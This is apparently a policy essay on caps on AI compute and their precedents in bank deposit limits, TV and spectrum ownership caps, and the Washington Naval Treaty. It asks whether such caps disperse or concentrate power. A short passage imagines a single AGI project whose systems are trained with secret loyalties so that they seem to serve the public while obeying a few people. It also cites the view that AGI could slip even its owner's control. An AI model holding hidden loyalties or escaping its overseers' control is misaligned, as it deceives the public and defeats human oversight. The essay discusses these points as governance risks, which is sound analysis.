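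An exemption would let companies agree to a cap but would not require them to. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg resisted the call for pacing, and a company that stayed out could gain ground on those that joined. A law imposing the same cap on every company would remove both problems, since the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes Amodei's view that regulating all US frontier companies is the most effective method of pacing, because it covers those unwilling to cooperate.

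Congress may become more receptive to AI legislation when Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders have joined calls for a bill, though the White House may oppose it. Such a law would put American companies under one rule but would not bind companies in China.

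## Whether caps spread power or concentrate it

If Congress put the same cap on every American AI company, the largest might still get further ahead of the others, depending on what the law limits and who enforces it. Few people who design caps have examined this closely, because most want to prevent dangerous AI no matter who builds it. The table sorts the main proposals by their stated aims.

| Stated aim | Proposal | Limit |
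|---|---|---|
| Prevent dangerous AI | Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP per training run |
| Prevent dangerous AI | Miotti's treaty | 10^24 FLOP per system |
| Prevent dangerous AI | MAGIC | 10^24 FLOP for everyone except the consortium |
| Prevent dangerous AI | Keep the Future Human | 10^27 FLOP for training, 10^20 FLOP/s for running |
| Prevent dangerous AI | Larsen and Dean | 15% of a company's compute for capabilities work |
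| Prevent dangerous AI and keep power dispersed | PauseAI | No training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| Prevent dangerous AI and keep power dispersed | Plan A | A ceiling for all companies that rises in steps |
| Preserve a national or allied lead and prevent dangerous AI | AI Diffusion Rule | Chip quotas for most countries |
| Preserve a national or allied lead and prevent dangerous AI | Belfield | Restricted access to chips, with no fixed number |
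| Only stop one actor from pulling ahead | None with a number | |

Aguirre worries about concentrated power too, but he expects AGI to be "power-absorbing rather than power-granting", so that even its owner would lose control.

Some researchers have discussed caps that would leave developers with nearly equal computing power, though the purpose is to slow dangerous AI. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) considers limiting how many operations each developer may use in a given period, or how much hardware each may own. In one example, nobody could own more than five H100s. The paper examines how many past innovations researchers could have developed under various caps, and concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow the improvement of methods dramatically.

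### Three companies under three caps

Suppose three companies hold 60, 30 and 10 units of compute.

A cap on the computing power used in each training run doesn't take chips from any of the three, so the largest still has 60% of the total. If the cap is low enough for all three to reach, they can train equally large models, but the largest can still run six times as many experiments as the smallest. If only the largest can reach the cap, its rivals gain little.

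Suppose three companies hold 60, 30 and 10 units of computing power. A cap of 25 units per company would leave them with 25, 25 and 10. The largest company's share would fall from 60% to about 42%, and the smallest company's share would rise from 10% to about 17%, even though it bought no chips. This assumes that the other 40 units go out of use. If the two larger companies sold them instead, the smallest could buy 15 and a new company could buy 25, leaving four companies with a quarter each.

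An allocation cap of 15% gives the three companies 9, 4.5 and 1.5 units for research. The ratios are the same as before.

Governments could also reduce the leader's share without capping anyone, by building public computing power. In the example, adding 40 public units would lower the leader's share to 43%, almost the same as under the per-entity cap. The European Union is doing something similar on a small scale. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how a joint European body that pools public supercomputers has set up "AI Factories", which let European users train models on those machines. But public computing would raise the total from 100 units to 140, while the per-entity cap could cut it to 60, so someone who mainly feared dangerous AI would prefer the cap.

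### Limiting a company's share

No published proposal appears to set a numerical cap on one company's share of the world's AI compute expressly to prevent concentrated power. The survey *LLM Harms* (2025) reports that antitrust scholars have argued for "compute quotas" modelled on limits for radio spectrum, but it gives no figure. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, suggests that competition authorities may need to intervene when exclusive deals cut rivals off from compute. Such intervention would restrict how a company behaves without limiting its size.

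Plan A comes closest to specifying how widely compute would be spread, though its figure is a forecast and not a rule. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the plan's designers expect that by 2035 about ten companies would have at least 25% as much compute as the largest. If the other nine each had exactly 25% as much, the largest would hold about 31% of the ten companies' total.

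A share cap would have to count chips either by owner or by user. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, said in December 2025 that three companies controlled two-thirds of AI compute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025) reports. But Epoch AI thinks that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. A cap on ownership would therefore restrict a lot of computing that isn't used to build the most advanced models, while a cap on use could target the developers of those models.

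A percentage cap is also hard to comply with by switching chips off, because that shrinks the total as well. A company limited to a share s may hold at most

s / (1 − s) × everyone else's compute

Under a 40% limit, the largest company in the example could keep only about 27 of its 60 units, because its rivals have 40 between them. The second company's 30 units would then be 45% of the new total, so it would have to cut too. The two would end up with 20 units each and the third with 10, leaving half the original compute. If the largest company instead sold 20 units to the smallest, the three would have 40, 30 and 30, and no compute would be lost. A share cap meant only to disperse power should therefore require companies to sell their excess chips.

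Tradable permits could undermine a cap on how much computing power one company may use. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes such permits for FLOP (floating-point operations, a measure of computation) to reward efficiency and make AI more accessible, and shows mathematically that a profit-seeking company would use fewer FLOP under this system. But even if total use fell, one company could still account for most of it. If three companies each received 20 permits, the largest could buy ten from each rival and hold 40 of the 60. To prevent this, regulators would also have to limit how many permits one company could own.

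### How caps could disperse power

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes an intelligence explosion so fast that the first project to build AGI decides what happens next. The project could share its power, for example by publishing its models, but nobody could force it to. The faster AI improves, the more likely it is that one project gains this much power.

A ceiling on capability or training helps spread power because the leader has to wait once it reaches the ceiling. If the leader is three months ahead, its rivals catch up three months later, and they all stay level until somebody raises the ceiling.

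A ceiling also puts the most advanced permitted models within reach of countries that are far behind. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates American capacity in October 2025 at 1,079,000 H100-equivalents and that of the other G7 countries together at 79,000. At 40% utilisation, the United States could have trained a model at Aguirre's ceiling of 10^27 FLOP in about four weeks, and the others together could have done so in about a year. Without a ceiling, the United States could keep training larger models.

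An allocation cap could prolong the leading company's advantage over its competitors. If the cap slowed every company threefold, a three-month lead would become nine months, unless the followers caught up by copying. But legislators and courts would also have three times as long to respond to each advance.

Astral Codex Ten expects Plan A's rising ceiling to produce three to five countries and 10 to 15 companies with about equally good AI. That depends partly on the plan's rule that companies publish their research, because equal quotas do much less to even out AI capabilities if the leader keeps its methods secret. If the largest company in the example got three times as much out of each chip as its rivals, the cap of 25 units would lower its share of effective compute only from 82% to 68%.

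Competition may already be helping to spread power among AI developers. According to the OECD, the number of developers offering the best combinations of quality and price rose from two to eight in three years, and developers usually stay in that group for only a few months. This weakens the case for share caps today. It is weaker evidence against caps in a future where AI does most AI research, because a small lead could then grow before anyone caught up.

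### How caps could concentrate it

A cap can also protect the companies it restrains. Quotas based on what each company already has are the easiest to negotiate, since nobody has to give up any chips. In the example, such quotas would fix the shares at 60, 30 and 10, and a newcomer would have to buy quota from a competitor or ask the government for some. Audits and secure data centres also cost a small company a larger part of its income.

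Companies may try to influence the regulator. Tom's Hardware quotes a warning by Sastry and colleagues that powerful actors, including corporations, may try to use the government's control over compute for their own purposes. Governments could also abuse this control. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the same research, says that compute governance can infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* points out that the features that make compute easy to cap also let states and corporations use it as a means of control.

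Lifland and colleagues consider compute limits harder for a government to abuse than limits on assessed risk, because a compute limit applies equally to every frontier company, so a government cannot use it to punish one it dislikes. The number itself would be the same for every company, but officials would also decide whose records to audit most closely and which borderline projects count as capabilities work. They could use either power against a particular company.

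Critics of Plan A have called its chip rules a global surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten compares the rules to American controls on addictive medicines, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. The author expects little effect on ordinary people, because training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. But if production of these devices seemed likely to double, he says, governments might have to tax them or require chips that cannot train AI. He also says the Trump administration introduced several intrusive chip rules in January 2026, including identity checks on chip makers' customers, and hardly anyone objected.

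This is a good answer to people who worry about their laptops, but the comparison with medicines works less well for data centres, because a drug inspector can't stop every patient's treatment at once. If AI did much of the world's work, either the United States or China could use Plan A's shut-off controls to threaten an entire economy.

MIRI's rules would affect more people directly. "But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, acknowledges that something would be lost if nobody could own more than about eight unmonitored H100s. Few private owners would notice this limit, but the ban on some AI research would affect scientists no matter how few chips they own.

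A government might also adopt only part of a plan. Plan A would ban the training of new open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and rely on its publication rule to compensate. Astral Codex Ten concedes that a less idealistic government could pass the ban without the rule, which would concentrate power more than doing nothing.

### The monopoly objection to a joint project

A joint project exempt from the caps has no competitors by design. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that Western countries should not merge their AGI projects into one, because that would concentrate too much power. It stresses that this conclusion is very uncertain.

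Forethought expects a single project to concentrate power. The project would have more resources than any of those it replaced, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise and motive to expose its mistakes. It would not need to sell its best systems to keep up with rivals, so everyone else would have less access to advanced AI. It would also work more closely with the US government, which is led by one person, and the two would be less able to check each other.

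At worst, a few people could use a single project to seize power. They could keep the most capable systems for themselves, or train them to have secret loyalties, so that the AI appeared to serve the public while obeying particular people. With several projects, more independent experts might notice this.

Merging the projects would end the race between Western companies, and one project could probably afford better security. But Forethought expects China to respond by speeding up and trying harder to steal the models. It also thinks regulation could limit racing between Western companies without a merger.

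A project like MAGIC, which would include China, would largely avoid the problem of a Chinese response, but it would make the monopoly more complete because no other country would have a comparable project. Its supporters can reply that a race may also end with a single winner, and that a monopoly in which many countries vote would be better than one owned by a company. The strength of that reply depends on how well the safeguards work.

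Members of a joint project could vote in proportion to the compute they contribute. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the EU 5%. If every country contributed the same fraction of its chips, the United States could win any vote that needed a two-thirds majority. Under a 90% rule, the United States and China would both have to agree, but they would need no other member. Giving every country an equal vote would prevent this, but the United States would then supply about three-quarters of the project's chips and could easily be outvoted.

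Aguirre's shared licences suit a joint project, since several governments could each hold a key to its data centres. If seven of ten governments had to approve continued operation, any four could stop the project. This arrangement is stronger than a vote, because the chips would stop working even if the managers ignored the decision. It protects the members from one another, but seven governments acting together could still use the project against everyone else.

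MAGIC promises to share benefits with its members. This would make people better off without giving them any control, and the project could stop sharing them if it no longer needed its members. Forethought suggests going further by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them. More people could then use advanced AI, but every seller would still depend on the project for its models.

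Forethought would also restrict what the project may do, for example by forbidding it to lobby politicians or invest in media companies. It considers all such safeguards weaker than competition, because they are policies that someone can reverse. Companies have to respond to competitors or lose business, but there may be nothing to make a powerful enough project follow its own rules.

These safeguards reduce the danger of a monopoly but do not fully answer the objection. Divided control reduces the danger most, provided that governments with opposing interests hold the keys and no small group can gather enough of them to take control. Pooled quotas add some protection because each member keeps its own chips.

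Abecassis and colleagues propose a joint project that would not have a monopoly. Countries other than the United States and China would pool their chips, researchers and data to build frontier models and compete with the two leaders. They would need a lot of money. The paper projects that a leading training cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028. The project would spread power among more countries, but without a cap it would also add another competitor to the race.

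### Whether a halt carries less authoritarian risk

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of their treaty, such as the central data centres and the tracking of researchers, but argue that the present course is much worse. If a private company builds a superintelligence that does what its makers want, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" might control the most powerful technology in history, and nobody may ever be able to remove them. A halt, they argue, would give governments time to prepare.

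The argument is strongest for people who are more optimistic than MIRI about alignment. Ruling the world through a superintelligence requires controlling it, so this kind of dictatorship is less likely if alignment is less likely to succeed. Suppose an aligned superintelligence would lead to permanent dictatorship half the time. Someone who gives alignment an 80% chance of success would put the risk of dictatorship on the present course at 40%, while someone who gives it a 5% chance would put the risk at 2.5%.

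The treaty's own risk builds up because the halt might last for decades. If its enforcement powers added a 0.5% chance each year of lasting authoritarian rule, the total over 30 years would be about 14%, well below 40% but far above 2.5%. On these invented figures, the pessimist about alignment should expect more authoritarian risk from the halt than from the race. The pessimist would still choose the halt because the race would probably kill everyone, but would need to defend it for that reason.

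Scher and colleagues can reply that abuse of the treaty would be easier to undo than rule by a dictator with a superintelligence, who might never face another election. Americans could elect a president who withdrew from the treaty. But Chinese citizens cannot vote out their government, and the treaty would give it a new reason to track researchers.

Scher and colleagues suggest multilateral control, narrowly defined powers and transparency as safeguards. Multilateral control would help against secret training, because American and Chinese inspectors would watch each other. It would do little to stop a government from using an existing model to read citizens' private messages, since running old models would stay legal and inspectors would not be responsible for finding that kind of abuse. Transparency is hard to combine with a research ban, because officials could not explain exactly what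 they had banned without revealing some of it. The claim of lower authoritarian risk is therefore more convincing for limits on large data centres than for restrictions on research.

Power could also become concentrated when the halt ends. Scher and colleagues suggest that world leaders might try to prevent this first, but the United States and China would decide whether the precautions were good enough, and they would probably be the two most powerful members of any joint project that followed.

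## Precedents: ownership caps in banking, broadcasting and spectrum

American law has long limited how much of certain industries one owner may hold, and the results give some idea of how a per-entity cap on compute might fare. Congress capped the growth of the largest banks in 1994 and 2010. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, capped ownership of television stations from 1941 and holdings of mobile-phone frequencies from 1994. The bank limits are still in force. The FCC ended its cap on frequencies in 2003, and its television cap will end in January 2027 unless a court intervenes.

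### Banks: a limit on acquisitions

The Riegle-Neal Act of 1994 made it much easier for a bank to buy banks in other states. It also barred regulators from approving any such purchase that would give the buyer more than 10% of all deposits in American banks.

Section 622 of the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the financial crisis of 2007–09, also bars a financial company from taking over another company if the combined company would have more than 10% of the liabilities of all financial companies. Liabilities are roughly what a company owes, and for most banks the law calculates them as assets weighted by risk, minus the bank's own capital. The limit is meant to protect financial stability and counter the belief that some institutions are too big to fail, according to the Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Study & Recommendations Regarding Concentration Limits on Large Financial Companies*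 (2011). The Council, a panel of American financial regulators, put total liabilities at roughly $14.3 trillion at the end of 2009, which would have made the limit about $1.4 trillion. Only four companies had at least half that much.

Neither limit stops a bank from growing by attracting customers. A bank with 9% of deposits can reach 12% that way and keep them all, though it can't then buy a healthy bank in another state. In 1994 no bank was large enough for the deposit cap to affect it. As the Financial Stability Oversight Council recounts, acquisitions later brought three banks up to the cap, and Bank of America passed it by buying institutions that the cap didn't cover. Section 622 has since broadened the cap to include borrowing other than deposits, so a company gains less by financing itself in other ways.

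Under the Federal Reserve's *Concentration Limits on Large Financial Companies* (2014), one company controls another if it has 25% of any class of voting shares, can choose most of the directors, or has a controlling influence over management. An American bank must count its worldwide liabilities toward the limit, while a foreign bank counts only those of its American operations, plus all the liabilities of any American company it buys. The Financial Stability Oversight Council worried that this difference could leave more of the largest financial companies foreign-owned. A company that breaks the limit may have to sell what it bought.

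The Federal Reserve's *Concentration Limit (Regulation XX)* (2014) forbids companies to arrange their business to evade the limit. A company above the limit may still take over a failing bank or make acquisitions that add no more than $2 billion to its liabilities in twelve months, but it normally needs the Federal Reserve's written consent.

JPMorgan Chase used the deposit cap's exemption for failing banks in 2023. It already held more than 10% of American deposits, so it could not have bought a healthy bank in another state. But on 1 May regulators closed First Republic, a large Californian bank whose depositors had been withdrawing their money, and JPMorgan took over its roughly $92 billion of deposits and most of its assets. The exemption exists because a rescue can spare the deposit insurance fund some of the cost of a collapse. But the banks best able to rescue a large competitor at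 short notice are the ones the cap is supposed to restrain, and JPMorgan did not have to give up the deposits afterwards.

Despite the limits, large banks have continued to grow, according to the Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Study of the Effects of Size and Complexity of Financial Institutions* (2025), although the savings from further growth may be limited beyond a certain size. The Roosevelt Institute (2024), a progressive think tank, has called for tighter limits. The existing limits have probably lasted partly because they never required a bank to shrink.

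### Television: from three stations to no limit

In 1941, the FCC limited each television owner to three stations, and almost every change since then has loosened the rule. The history below comes from the FCC's *Amendment of Section 73.3555(e) of the Commission’s Rules* (2026), a draft of the order that repealed the cap.

| Year | Limit for one owner | Who set it |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 3 stations | FCC |
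| 1944 | 5 stations | FCC |
| 1954 | 7 stations | FCC |
| 1984 | 12 stations | FCC |
| 1985 | 12 stations reaching 25% of households | FCC |
| 1996 | 35% of households | Congress |
| 2003 | 45% of households | FCC |
| 2004 | 39% of households | Congress |
| 2026 | None, from January 2027 | FCC |

Congress partly reversed the FCC's 2003 increase, setting the cap at 39% rather than returning it to 35%. Viacom and News Corporation, which owned the CBS and Fox networks, already had more stations than a 35% cap would allow, and 39% was just high enough to let them keep all their stations.

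An owner's reach is the percentage of American households in the markets where it has stations, whether or not anyone there watches them. For a station on UHF frequencies, the FCC counts only half the households. When the FCC adopted this discount in 1985, UHF signals faded faster with distance than VHF signals (FCC 2016). An owner with only UHF stations could therefore reach 78% of households under a 39% cap. The rule had other exceptions before 1996. An FCC order from that year describes one that allowed owners an extra 5% of households if they reached them through minority-controlled stations.

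The reason for the UHF discount disappeared in 2009, when full-power stations finished switching to digital broadcasting, for which UHF channels work at least as well as VHF. The FCC abolished the discount in August 2016 but let existing groups keep their stations. Owners of UHF stations objected, and in April 2017 the agency restored it, reasoning that it couldn't change the discount without reconsidering the whole cap.

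In March 2026 the FCC's Media Bureau waived the cap so that Nexstar could buy TEGNA, another owner of local stations. According to the Free State Foundation's *The FCC Must Concurrently Consider the Impact of Greater Television Station Consolidation* (2026), the combined company would reach about 80% of households, or 54.5% after the discount. In approving the deal, the bureau pointed out that Nexstar would own less than 15% of television stations. The Washington Examiner's *FCC removes TV broadcasters’ market share cap* (2026) reported in August that the deal was held up in court.

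The full commission voted 2–1 in August to abolish the cap. It argued that viewers can now turn to streaming and social media, and that audience reach is a poor measure of an owner's market power. Under the final rule, which the FCC (2026) published in November, officials will judge each large merger by its effects on local service, competition and the diversity of viewpoints.

Case-by-case review shifts the burden of proof. Under the cap, a company had to justify a waiver to exceed 39%. Mondaq's *FCC Eliminates National Television Audience Reach Cap* (2026) explains that opponents of a merger should now, under the new guidance, show what harm that particular deal would do compared with what would otherwise happen in the market.

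Officials also gain discretion. The Los Angeles Times' *FCC votes in favor of lifting limits on TV station ownership* (2026) reports fears that the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, will use that discretion to reward owners friendly to President Trump. Carr has repeatedly threatened the licences of stations whose coverage annoys the president. The waiver for Nexstar shows that a numerical cap doesn't eliminate favouritism, but an official who grants a waiver must at least admit that the deal exceeds the limit.

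Whether the FCC may repeal the cap depends on whether the agency or Congress has the power to change it. The 2004 law told the agency to modify its rules, and the agency maintains that it can therefore modify them again. In 2002, a federal court took a similar view of the earlier 35% cap, remarking that if Congress had wanted to prevent changes "it need only have enshrined the 35% cap in the statute itself". Commissioner Anna M. Gomez, who dissented, says only Congress can change the cap (*Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, 2026). A coalition of unions and nonprofit groups has asked a federal appeals court to suspend the repeal while it considers their challenge (TV Technology, *Coalition Asks Appeals Court to Block FCC's Repeal of TV Ownership Rule*).

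In the United States, one owner could have at most 20 AM and 20 FM radio stations until Congress ended the national limit in 1996. Clear Channel grew from about 40 stations that year to about 1,200 in 2002. The FCC describes its experience with case-by-case review of radio deals as positive.

### Spectrum: from a cap to a screen

Mobile-phone companies need licences to use radio frequencies, or spectrum, measured in megahertz (MHz). In 1994, as the FCC prepared to auction licences for new mobile networks, it decided that no company could hold more than 45 MHz in one area. About 180 MHz was available for mobile service, so the cap left room for at least four competitors.

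The FCC generally counted a licence towards the cap of anyone who owned 20% or more of the company holding it, a stricter test than the 25% used for banks. An investor with such a stake in two companies could therefore exceed the cap even if neither company did.

The FCC raised the cap to 55 MHz for rural areas in 1999 and for the whole country in 2001, when it also decided to end the cap at the start of 2003. It has since reviewed deals case by case. In 2004, when reviewing Cingular's purchase of AT&T Wireless, the FCC began using a screen set at about a third of the suitable spectrum in an area. A deal that exceeds the screen gets a closer look, but the FCC may still approve it, so in compute policy terms the screen is a threshold rather than a cap. The screen was 70 MHz at first and rose to 95 MHz in 2007, after the FCC began counting a newly available band.

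Prices fell steeply while the cap was in force. Operators' average revenue per minute of calls dropped from about 47 cents in 1994 to 11 cents in 2002. But new digital networks and newly auctioned spectrum added capacity in those years, and the price per minute kept falling after the cap ended, so these figures do not show what effect the cap had.

Ownership became more concentrated without the spectrum cap. The United States had six national operators in 2003 and three after T-Mobile bought Sprint in 2020. Comparisons between countries give a better idea of what such mergers do. Christos Genakos, Tommaso Valletti and Frank Verboven, economists who studied 33 countries from 2002 to 2014, estimated that going from four equal operators to three would raise customers' bills by about 16% and each operator's investment by about 19%. Opponents of a compute cap could similarly argue that a few large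 companies would invest more than many small ones, although anyone who fears dangerous AI would see that extra investment as a drawback.

### Navies: limits on the fleet and on the ship

Unlike American ownership rules, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 bound rival governments, as a compute treaty would. It limited each country's total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and the size of each ship. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons. At that size, the totals allowed fifteen ships each for the United States and Britain, nine for Japan, and five each for France and Italy.

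A compute treaty could combine a per-entity cap with a per-run cap in the same way. The Washington Naval Treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but not the number a country could build, so navies competed in cruisers at or near the limit. The United States, Britain and Japan had to negotiate totals for them in 1930. A per-run cap on its own would similarly allow any number of training runs at or just under the limit.

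The treaty's definition of tonnage left out fuel and reserve water for the boilers, and designers exploited the exclusion. The treaty provided for no inspectors. Governments reported the tonnage of their own ships, and some Japanese and Italian cruisers were heavier than declared.

Japan refused to scrap its new battleship *Mutsu*, so the treaty made exceptions that let Japan keep it, the United States finish two more battleships and Britain build two new ones. Japan later demanded equality with the United States and Britain. When they refused, it gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936.

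### What the precedents suggest for compute

Banks and navies have responded to caps by expanding in areas the caps did not count. Bank of America bought institutions outside the deposit cap, and navies built cruisers when battleships were capped. If a compute cap covered only chips designed for training, companies would have the same reason to use other chips for research. A per-entity cap should therefore count any chip that is useful for AI research, much as section 622 counts most kinds of borrowing. Regulators would also need something like the banking test of controlling influence. A cloud company that owned 24% of an AI developer and supplied all its chips would fall just below the 25% line, but it might have more power over the developer than most shareholders do.

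The choice of measure matters as much for compute as it did for Nexstar. A company with old chips might own 30% of the world's AI chips but have only 15% of their total speed. The UHF discount shows that a bad conversion factor can be hard to remove. A treaty might count some chips at half their speed because they were poor at training. If better software later fixed that, companies that had bought those chips would fight to keep the discount.

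A limit modelled on the banking rules would barely slow AI companies, which add most of their compute by buying new chips. A company at its limit could order a million chips but could not take over a rival that owned 10,000. The rule would still stop the leading company from buying its competitors.

Percentage caps need an up-to-date total, which is much easier to produce for banking than for AI compute. Each July the Federal Reserve publishes the average of the previous two year-end totals, and companies use that figure for the next twelve months. Suppose the world's AI compute was 100 units at the end of one year and tripled every year. The average of the first two year-end totals would be 200 units, so a 10% cap would be 20 units. By the time the cap took effect the following July, the actual total would be about 520 units, and a year later it would be about 1,560. The 10% cap would therefore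 limit a company to about 4% of actual compute at first and 1.3% by the end of the twelve months. A regulator would need to update the total every month or rely on forecasts.

Warnings would also have to come sooner. The Federal Reserve proposed that some companies give notice before a deal that would leave them with more than 8% of liabilities, but dropped the idea after companies said they could monitor themselves. An AI company with 8% of the world's compute would pass 10% in less than seven months if its compute tripled each year while the world's total doubled.

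The case for exempting buyers of a failing company from the cap is weaker in AI than in banking, because no public fund insures an AI developer's customers and a receiver could sell the chips in lots to several buyers. Still, if a large developer went bankrupt, its biggest competitors might be the only companies able to buy its data centres at once. A regulator could let a competitor take over urgent work, such as guarding the models against theft, and give it a year to sell the chips that put it over the cap.

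None of these caps sets a higher limit for an enterprise run jointly by the parties it restricts, so they provide no direct model for a joint AI project. JPMorgan's purchase does suggest that if a treaty lets such a project exceed the cap, it should specify in advance what happens to the project's chips and models when that permission ends, because the project's managers will have little reason to give them up voluntarily.

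The deposit cap has stayed at 10% for 32 years, probably in part because Congress put the number in a statute. The FCC kept its television cap in its own rules, even when Congress dictated the figure. Writing a compute cap into the text of a treaty could similarly protect it from lobbying. But a compute cap has to fall as training methods improve, and a number that is hard to raise is usually hard to lower too. The treaty could let its technical body lower the cap but require every member's legislature to approve an increase. Governments would have to trust that body much more than they would under MIRI's draft.

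### Where the comparison fails

The television and spectrum caps exist mainly to protect competition and the variety of owners and viewpoints. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Communications Commission (FCC) Media Ownership Rules* (2018) lists these among the FCC's aims. If such a cap is too loose, viewers may lose some local reporting or customers may pay more, but a later government can break up the companies responsible, whereas there may be no later chance to correct a loose cap meant to prevent dangerous AI. Section 622 is closer in purpose to an AI cap, because the failure of a very large bank can harm people who never dealt with it.

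But even section 622 limits only each company's share of the total. Ten companies with 10% each would comply, even if the whole industry grew a hundredfold. So it is a reasonable model for keeping one AI company from dominating the others, but a poor one for preventing AI that is too dangerous for anyone to build.

The American caps also rely on a regulator that can block a change of ownership in advance. The FCC must approve the licence transfer before anyone can buy a television station, and banks need approval to merge. In most places a company can buy chips without permission, and it can build its next data centre in another country. The naval treaty had no common regulator, but a battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreign agents could watch. A company can install thousands of chips within months in a building that looks like a warehouse.

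A chip becomes more useful as methods improve and is worth more to some companies than to others, whereas a dollar of deposits is worth the same to every bank. The television cap took 19 years to rise from 25% to 39% of households, and each increase required a public decision. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a fixed compute cap would in effect loosen by the same proportion in about five months, without any public decision.
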